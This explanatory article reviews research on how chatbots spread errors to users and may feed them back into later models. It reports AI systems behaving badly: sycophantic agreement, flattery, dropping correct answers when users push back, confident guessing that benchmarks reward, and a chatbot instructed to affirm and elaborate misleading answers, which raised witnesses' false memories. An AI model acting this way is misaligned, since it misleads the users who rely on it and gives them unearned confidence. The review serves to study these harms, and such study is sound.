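# How language models reinforce their users' beliefs, and the worry about model collapse

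## The two worries and the loop that would join them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on a very large body of earlier text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, and search engines now use them to write the summaries above their results. Many people accept what these systems tell them without checking it. One worry is that these people may pick up a model's mistakes, or grow surer of mistakes they had already made. The other worry is that models may get worse because developers train them on text from the web, some of which earlier models wrote. Over several generations, such training can make a model lose its rare content and then its quality, a decline that researchers call model collapse.

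The two worries combine if people carry errors from one model to the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn what people believe, reinforce those beliefs in the text they generate, then learn the reinforced beliefs and repeat them to users.

A great many people could take part. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in the autumn of 2026, up from 650 million a year before, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). These figures can't be added together, because they count different things and the same person can be in both. In the United States, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half use chatbots,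 and about a quarter use them daily. Around four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% get news from them. Six in ten read the AI summaries in search results, so at least roughly a tenth of adults read generated answers but never use a chatbot.

### One false date and four links

In an invented example, a woman writing about the seaside town of Orrin Bay asks a chatbot when the town's footbridge opened. It opened in 1931, but the chatbot answers 1913. She believes it and puts 1913 on her local history page. Later, a developer trains a new model on web text that includes her page, or a chatbot looks the page up while answering somebody else, and that person reads that the bridge opened in 1913.

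The loop has four steps. A model generates a false claim, a user believes it, the user publishes it, and a later model learns it in training or finds it in a search. Any of these steps can fail. The chatbot might have answered "I don't know." The woman might have read the plaque at the bridge, or believed the date but never written it down. Pages with the right year might outnumber hers.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each link after the first holds one time in ten. Then one false answer in a thousand gets all the way round the loop. That is a small fraction, but a billion people ask for a great many answers, and a single page can have many readers. Neither the small fraction nor the large scale settles the matter, because nobody can work out the real numbers by reasoning alone.

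Evidence about one link in the loop also doesn't establish another. An experiment in which people copy a chatbot's wrong answers tests whether they believe the chatbot, but not whether they would publish what they copied. Experiments in which a model deteriorates after training on its own output usually involve no people.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they have the program predict each next fragment of a word in an enormous collection of text. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the fragments that actually came next slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which continues a text in the manner of the texts it learned from. Whatever the model contains about the bridge at Orrin Bay comes from the faint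 effect of a few sentences on those numbers, since nobody enters facts one at a time.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They first train it on example conversations with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then they show human raters pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

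A false statement that a language model presents as fact is a hallucination. Base models copy some errors from their training text, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce errors even if every training sentence were true. Anyone can use a base model to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those the model gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would therefore sort well. When true and false statements can't be sorted reliably, the model must also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate of sorting errors or more.

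A model has no pattern to help it sort correct statements from incorrect ones when the facts are arbitrary. It can learn the patterns of spelling, but nothing predicts a stranger's birthday, so 364 wrong dates look as good as the right one. Kalai and colleagues use the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many never appear, and from this they derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The opening dates of small-town footbridges are facts of this kind. The sentence around the date follows a pattern that the model has seen thousands of times, so the model can write a fluent sentence with the wrong year.

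An assistant need not hallucinate, though. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never do so, and Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They attribute its persistence after post-training to how the field scores models. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge. On such a test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

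They have shown that the incentive exists. It is less clear how much of the remaining error the incentive explains, since raters can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

### Why ratings can reward agreement

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that matching the user's own views was among the features that best predicted which of two answers people would prefer. A reward model trained on such choices can learn to favor agreement. Training a language model to score well on that reward model then amplifies the bias, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes mathematically. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate what the user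 has said, whether or not it is true. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

Ratings explain only part of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of openly available models, from base models through each stage of post-training. It found two behaviours that most people had seen as one.

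One behaviour is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" placed above the question. Every base model showed it before any human had rated its answers, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. The other behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answer. The released assistants dropped it more than half the time on the questions where their probabilities had favoured it least. Even on the fifth of questions where their probabilities had favoured it most, they dropped it 6% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right.

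The timing doesn't fit well with the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. In both model families whose intermediate stages the researchers could inspect, the models already gave way to users after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training then made this worse in one family and better in the other. So ratings can reward agreement, and sometimes do, but fixing the ratings would not be enough to eliminate the problem. The percentages shouldn't be applied to the assistants that a billion people use, because Yao and colleagues worked mostly with small models of seven or eight billion parameters, which picked a lettered answer without reasoning first.

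### Belief as a probability

Whether the woman in Orrin Bay "believes" the chatbot is too blunt a question for most of what follows. It is more useful to ask how probable she thinks the claim is before she hears the answer, which is her prior, and how probable she thinks it afterwards, which is her posterior. Bayes' rule says how to get from one to the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

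Say she gives 1913 a prior of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. She thinks the chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to say "1913" if the bridge opened that year as if it didn't. Her odds become 1.5 to 1, and her posterior is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. She has treated the chatbot's answer as weak evidence, and the shift is modest and reasonable.

Now she asks again and gets the same answer. If the second answer were independent of the first and equally reliable, her odds would rise to 2.25 to 1, about 69%, and five such answers in total would bring her to 88%. But answers from the same model with the same parameters are hardly independent. In the extreme case, where the second answer was bound to repeat the first, the repeated answer is equally probable whether or not the bridge opened in 1913. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should stay at 60%.

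The same holds if the answer depends on her. Suppose she asks, "It was 1913, wasn't it?" and the chatbot would say yes to any year she named. Its yes is then no evidence about the year, so her posterior should equal her prior. Evidence counts in full only when it is independent of what she already believes. If she doesn't know that the chatbot is echoing her, she will still move to 60%, without making any error of reasoning. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) builds its account on this point. A mistaken assumption about where the evidence came from is enough to give a user unwarranted confidence, even without wishful thinking.

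### Three different harms

Discussions of these worries often run together three things that can happen separately.

A user may acquire a new false belief, most naturally from a model's hallucination. For example, the woman had no opinion about the bridge, and now she thinks it opened in 1913.

A user may instead gain unearned confidence in a belief she already had. Perhaps her grandfather always said 1913, and the chatbot agreed when she mentioned it. She now believes the same thing more strongly, and the added confidence is unearned even if her grandfather was right. Batista and Griffiths distinguish sycophancy from hallucination on this basis, since hallucination introduces falsehoods while sycophancy returns the user's own beliefs to her with apparent support.

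The other worry is loss of variety, which nobody can detect by looking at one person. A hundred people who write about Orrin Bay with the same chatbot's help may all mention the footbridge and the lifeboat station and all leave out the old cannery, even if everything they write is true. Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as a measurable sign of lock-in, a state in which a belief has become dominant and further evidence no longer dislodges it. The sign is ambiguous, because if the whole town comes to agree on 1931, its people know more even though their views vary less. A chatbot that agreed with everybody might also make each side of a disagreement surer of itself without changing anyone's position, so confidence could rise while variety stayed the same.

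### Two ways back into a model

Once the false date is on a web page, it can return to a model through training or retrieval. Training changes the parameters, and it requires a developer to collect the page, keep it when filtering the data, and train a new model on it. Even then, one page among billions may have little effect. In retrieval, software searches web pages or documents while the model composes an answer, and adds the text it finds to the prompt beside the user's question. The parameters don't change, so a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon without any new training.

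Retrieval can also break the loop at its start. A chatbot that finds a page with the right year doesn't need to guess at a fact its training text barely covered. But it is then exposed to whatever the search returns. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, even a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it made the models more likely to choose that option, which gives some reason for concern. The experiments used single sentences and lettered options, so how far this extends to whole web pages is a guess.

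A chatbot's claims can also influence later models without being published, because developers collect ratings from people who have been using chatbots. Qiu and colleagues point out that post-training wrongly treats these ratings as independent of the models' influence. A rater who learned 1913 from one chatbot may mark down the next one for saying 1931. Correcting the history page would fix retrieval once the search index updated, but it would not change the rater's belief or correct a model whose parameters had already absorbed the date.

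## How often people adopt a model's wrong answers

In experiments, people who consult a chatbot that is wrong mostly give its answer as their own. The woman in Orrin Bay may still not believe the "1913" on her screen. If people usually rejected a chatbot's false statements, the loop would rarely get past its second link, and even a one-in-ten chance of acceptance would be a high estimate.

### Puzzles and a rigged chatbot

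Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult or ignore. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some work. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. In total, 1,372 people took part, and the analysis covers 9,593 trials (one person answering one puzzle).

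Study 1 tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include people who never opened the chat window, since participants consulted the chatbot on only a little over half of the trials. When they consulted it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

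The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points over all trials, is a better measure. If the chat window had no effect when people left it unopened, the fall must have been about 27 points on the trials where they consulted the chatbot.

Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it, and it didn't fall reliably as a participant received more wrong answers. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because even a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. But confidence rose by about 12 points, while accuracy rose by only about 5.

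Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person hands over part of the work but still judges the result. Across all their experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it on 73.2% of trials. They rejected its answer and found the right one on 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%.

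The experiments recorded people's answers, which makes it hard to tell how carefully they scrutinized the chatbot's. A participant who read the explanation closely and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the number without thinking. The 73% is therefore better read as how often people ended up with the chatbot's error than as how often they stopped thinking.

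People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed its wrong answers more often. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less affected by whether the chatbot was right. These findings are correlational. Part of the explanation may be that people who could solve the puzzles themselves could notice when the chatbot got them wrong.

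Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but had little effect on how often they followed wrong advice. In Study 2, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the limit was 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The 71.3% is well above what people scored alone with no time limit.

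### How reliable a chatbot has to be

If a chatbot that is wrong half the time can still help on average, there must be some lower level of reliability at which it stops helping. Shaw and Nave don't calculate that level, but their results from Study 1 allow a rough estimate. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. Using their figures rounded to 31%, 71% and 46%, a person with the chatbot solves 31% of puzzles when p is 0 and 71% when p is 1, and does as well as a person without it when

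31 + 40p = 46, so p = 0.375.

On these puzzles, then, access to the chatbot helped on average if it was right more than 36% of the time, or about 38% using the rounded figures.

The calculation draws a straight line between the two results, which assumes that people would consult and follow the chatbot at the same rates however reliable it was. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time in Study 1, so they didn't observe how people use one that is right 20% or 95% of the time. People would presumably stop consulting a chatbot once they noticed it was usually wrong, so it would do less harm than the line implies. If it was nearly always right, they might check its answers less and score below 31% when it was wrong. The calculation also treats every error as equally serious and describes an average participant. Someone who solves most of the puzzles alone has less to gain and needs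 a more reliable chatbot to benefit.

The threshold can be much higher on other tasks. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that assessed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, the explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are measured from the same starting point, the tool would have to be right more than about 62% of the time for laypeople to benefit overall, because gains and losses balance where 13p = 21(1 − p), with p the share of cases the AI gets right.

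### Giving up "I don't know"

People who can't answer a question can suspend judgment by saying "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured whether a chatbot makes people less willing to do this, which Shaw and Nave didn't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports their five experiments with 3,132 people.

The participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. In the first experiment participants could query it live, and in the others they received answers it had given earlier. Because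 the advice was almost always wrong, sensible reliance on a good source could not explain any drop in suspended judgment.

Participants in the first experiment suspended judgment on 36% of questions without AI and 6% with it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last three experiments, some participants also earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for suspending judgment.

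| Study | Money at stake | Suspended judgment, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

When no money was at stake, the number of correct answers fell by more than half with AI. Filling gaps where people knew nothing would not have lowered that number, so participants must have dropped answers that they knew or could have worked out. In Study 3 without payment, the share of questions answered wrongly rose from about 40% to almost 90%. Participants were also more confident with AI. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

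In Study 4, the advice appeared beside each question whether or not participants wanted it, much as AI summaries appear above search results. Participants suspended judgment about as rarely as when they had to ask for the advice. The effect evidently does not require people to decide to consult an AI, which matters for the many people who read search summaries but never open a chatbot.

The setting may have exaggerated the effect. A participant earning thirty pence for a survey about film trivia could reasonably take an answer on the screen as the response the researchers expected, and a wrong answer about a cartoon turtle had no consequences. The high confidence ratings suggest that participants weren't purely indifferent, though the ratings may partly reflect confidence in the AI. The scoring rules also accepted one of the three stored AI answers about the turtle, "green", as correct. If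 anything, that made the AI's effect on accuracy look smaller.

### Deferring to a source that is usually right

A good reply to both sets of experiments is that it makes sense to defer to a source that is usually right. If the woman in Orrin Bay knows that a chatbot gets nine opening dates in ten right, then an answer of 1913 should make her much more confident in that year, and she will do better by accepting such answers than by guessing. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the other system is statistically superior. Participants in both studies had probably used assistants that worked well, and nobody told them that this one would be wrong on half the puzzles or on nearly all the film questions. Because the researchers set those error rates, the results don't show how often people adopt errors in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether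 people would suspend judgment as rarely if the advice were usually correct.

The reply justifies trusting a reliable source in general, but it doesn't help anyone catch the answers that are false. In Study 1, Shaw and Nave's participants followed right answers only 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot were wrong one time in ten and people followed its right and wrong answers at the rates in that study. Of the answers they adopted, 8.7% would be wrong, against 10% of the answers they received. Their judgment would barely lower the error rate, so the share of wrong answers they adopted would depend almost entirely on how often the chatbot was wrong.

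No single error rate describes current assistants, and most published figures come from test questions rather than people's own conversations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested models on dermatology. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7% of multiple-choice questions and 77.1% of open-ended questions from case reports published after its training. Its score on the open-ended questions rose to 80.5% when it could look up medical sources. Google's much weaker Gemma 3 correctly answered 37.5% of the open-ended questions without sources and 60.2% with them. Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to three leading assistants in July 2026. All three were wrong about which car one character drives, but they answered most of the other questions correctly.

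Models do much worse in tests that give them less information or include false information in the question. Euronews' *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* (2026) reports that models usually failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses early in a case, though they improved when they had the full clinical details. Researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York planted false medical claims in prompts to 20 models. According to Medical Brief, the models accepted the claims about 32% of the time, and the smallest or least advanced ones did so more than 60% of the time. These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

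People also ask questions in ways that tests don't. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) cautions that near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams don't necessarily mean a model will be accurate in real-world use. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' answers to real health questions that rested on false assumptions. They looked at ten answers in which GPT-5 corrected the assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% of the text or less, and the rest of the text answered the question as asked. A reader could easily keep the false assumption after reading such an answer, even if nothing in it was false.

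GPT-5's scores in dermatology are well above both 38% and 62%, so for many questions a person with a good assistant will probably be right more often than a person without one. But Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that the remaining errors will be more common for facts that rarely appear in training text, such as the opening date of a small-town footbridge. A user who came to trust the assistant by asking about well-known facts will trust it too much on obscure ones.

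### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias, a term psychologists used long before chatbots, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

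A trial with a language model had a similar result. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025 and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with sound advice scored 84.9%. The adjusted gap was 14 points. The scores average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether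 the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Chanda and colleagues got different results using errors the model made on its own. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, resisting the model's errors far more often than Shaw and Nave's participants did.

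The physicians may have deferred too little. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer only 64.3% of the time. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the model was right about 88% of the time on the 192 questions for which they had three physicians' ratings of the sources. The physicians' final accuracy was lower, at 82.6%, though on a somewhat different set of questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews earlier trials with a similar pattern. In one from 2026, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI didn't automatically do better than the AI alone. People who override a better source at random lose accuracy, so the goal should be for them to reject its wrong answers in particular, not just to adopt fewer of its answers.

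In Xu and colleagues' skin study, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, but Xu suggests that laypeople may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

### What reduces adoption, and what only seems to

People seem to defer more to an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Columbia DBMI reports this effect in both physicians and laypeople. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, which may be one reason those physicians resisted wrong answers as well as they did. People who ask a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer don't have a judgment of their own to protect them.

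Payment and immediate feedback help people reject wrong advice to some extent. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often too. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was 45.5%, against 30.7%. But payment and feedback also raised accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the other. The difference between those drops may be chance, because the unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person, but the results give no sign that the harm shrank. Shaw and Nave didn't test payment without feedback, and ordinary users seldom learn within seconds that a chatbot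 has misled them.

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that money would make people suspend judgment more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no weakening in any of the three experiments that tested it. In Study 3, where every question carried a reminder of the payment rule, the stakes raised suspended judgment by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paid participants also asked for advice less often and were right more often when they had access to it, but most of the effect of AI remained. Based on the averages in Study 3, a participant would have lost about 3 cents under the payment rule over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, while answering "I don't know" would have cost nothing.

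Warnings have had some success with doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases, three of which came with seriously wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers derived the light from the judgments of three other language models, so the physicians could see which answers to doubt, unlike with a general notice that chatbots can make mistakes. A light of this kind would fail whenever the other models shared the error.

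Explanations are a less dependable remedy. In Xu and colleagues' study, they made laypeople more likely to accept the AI's diagnosis whether or not it was right. The effect may depend on the format, however. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists rely on a model more appropriately, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

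Cited sources seem to help and harm in the same way, by making people more willing to accept the model's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they judged that at least one source supported it, and 34.0% of the time otherwise. When the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 2 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, and in 15 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the supporting sources weren't randomly assigned. A wrong answer that seems to have support may simply be more plausible, or the physician may have begun to believe it before rating the source. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a citation as a substitute for checking, since the physicians had the sources in front of them when they gave up right answers.

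Asking the chatbot whether it is sure is no better as a check, because Yao and colleagues found that assistants often drop correct answers when a user doubts them. The woman in Orrin Bay would do better with a source independent of the chatbot, such as the plaque on the bridge. It is harder to say how often people look for one. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether the participants who rejected the AI's advice had checked another source.

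## Whether the error remains after the model is gone

Shaw and Nave, like Marcoccia and colleagues, recorded people's answers while the AI was still available, so those answers are weak evidence of what people believed a day or a month later. Someone who types "green" into a film quiz because a chatbot suggested it may have forgotten that answer by evening. Whether people remember an answer hardly matters for part of the loop. If the woman in Orrin Bay pastes "1913" straight into her history page, the date stays there even if she forgets it. But she can only repeat it to a neighbor next month, or rate a later chatbot lower for saying 1931, if she remembers it.

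### Why an AI's errors might stick

Kidd and Birhane argued in *How AI can distort human beliefs* (2023), a short article in *Science*, that such errors do stay. They ran no experiment of their own. They combined older findings about how people learn with observations about chatbots, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ask a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when their beliefs are easiest to change.
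2. The answer comes in fluent, confident prose. A human speaker says "I think", hesitates or corrects herself, and a model's answer lacks these signs of doubt.
3. From early childhood, people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they think their source is confident and knowledgeable. Exaggerated claims about AI encourage them to think this of chatbots.
4. An answer ends the uncertainty even if it is wrong. Curiosity drops, and the person no longer weighs later evidence as openly.
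5. Repetition strengthens belief in a false statement, even one that contradicts what the person already knows, and people will meet the same errors repeatedly once search engines and phones have models built in.
6. One model gives the same errors to a great many people, who can pass them on to each other.

Kidd and Birhane conclude that nobody can easily correct the resulting beliefs afterwards, even if the developer finds the fault and repairs it.

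The claim that models never signal doubt is too strong, since their answers can include hedges or "I don't know". Later experiments have tested whether errors persist after the AI's help ends, whether they grow with repeated exposure, and whether people learn more from a source because they think it is an AI. They did not test the claim about curiosity, which still rests on studies of human learning that involved no chatbot. For the last premise, usage figures show how many people could receive the same error, but not how many pass it on.

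### Mistakes that people repeat on their own

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people work with a faulty AI and then took it away. Participants decided whether patients had an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of their tissue. Some also saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each picture, supposedly from an AI. The label was right on 50 of the 60 pictures, but always wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. People without the AI misclassified only about 6% of those ten.

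In the second experiment, with 199 people, the group with the AI got 35% of these pictures wrong. Everyone then classified 25 more pictures without the AI's labels. This time the AI group got 18% of the 40/60 pictures wrong, compared with 5% in the group that had never had the AI. A little under half of the AI's effect therefore remained. Going by the published averages and spreads, the gap between the groups was now about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

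The third experiment, with 197 people, found even less recovery. Errors on the 40/60 pictures fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Half of the participants did the task in the opposite order, first without the AI and then with it. They got 7% of these pictures wrong unaided and 37% wrong with the AI's labels, so practising first didn't protect them. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough either, since 81% of all participants said they had noticed some.

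Vicente and Matute write that the AI's influence lasts "in the long term", but their participants classified the unaided pictures in the same session, directly after the assisted ones. They suggest that people may have learned a wrong rule for borderline pictures, or may have needed time to start looking carefully again, in which case the errors would presumably wear off. Some pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and the AI had never given advice on those. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still leaned its way on 2.9 of five such pictures, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't used it (d = 0.37). A slow return of attention wouldn't explain a lean in one direction, so they had probably learned something. The learning may have been shallow, though, because these pictures had no right answer and following a remembered hint couldn't lead to a mistake.

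There is also a little evidence from clinical practice. Vicente and Matute's later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

### Small biases that grow with exposure

The AI in the tissue experiments had a large, fixed fault. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people that tested whether an AI could pick up a slight human bias and pass a larger one back to people.

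Researchers first showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people said "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these judgments, and the network classified 65% of new sets as sad. Another 50 people then judged each set before seeing the network's answer for it, so they couldn't have been copying that answer. In these initial judgments, they said "sad" 49.9% of the time before they encountered the network and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks with it. Judgments didn't drift this way when people saw other people's answers instead of the network's.

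The source's reputation also mattered, which is consistent with Kidd and Birhane's third premise. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "sad" judgments rose to only 55.3% by the last block.

The network exaggerated the participants' bias because their judgments were noisy, agreeing with the true answer only 63% of the time. A network trained on accurate labels with a three-point tilt toward "sad" reproduced that tilt, but it called every set sad when the labels were random with the same tilt. If a network can find no real pattern, it gets the most labels right by always giving the more common one. This limits how far the result extends, since a model trained on the judgments of people who mostly get things right is less likely to exaggerate their bias.

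Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots shows that the effect can also be beneficial. People estimated what percentage of the dots were moving to the right. After 30 rounds with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, 120 participants' estimates averaged 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 (d = 0.28). Another 50 people used only this algorithm, for five blocks, and their estimates averaged 5.0 points too high. An accurate algorithm reduced the 120 participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. By their measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally strongly, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

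In the experiments with faces and dots, the AI kept giving answers between people's judgments. A further experiment tested 100 people after the AI's output was gone. Before and after viewing a set of images, they chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. Some viewed pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had depicted financial managers as white men in 85% of cases. This group chose the white man 32% of the time before viewing the pictures and 38% afterwards, while people who viewed abstract patterns went from 28% to 27%. This test also came straight after exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed on how long the bias lasts.

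### False memories after a week

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did test people again later. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, though they had come on foot. The first group answered on a form, and the second answered a chatbot that only read out the questions. The third answered a chatbot that ran on a language model and was instructed to agree with participants' answers and elaborate on them. If a participant accepted that there was a car, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and explained how useful the footage would be. A fourth group, the control, got no misleading questions at this stage.

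All four groups then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people remembered as true.

| Group | Immediately | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The fixed-script chatbot did not reliably produce more false memories than the form, so being questioned in a chat window seems to matter little compared with a chatbot's agreement and invented detail.

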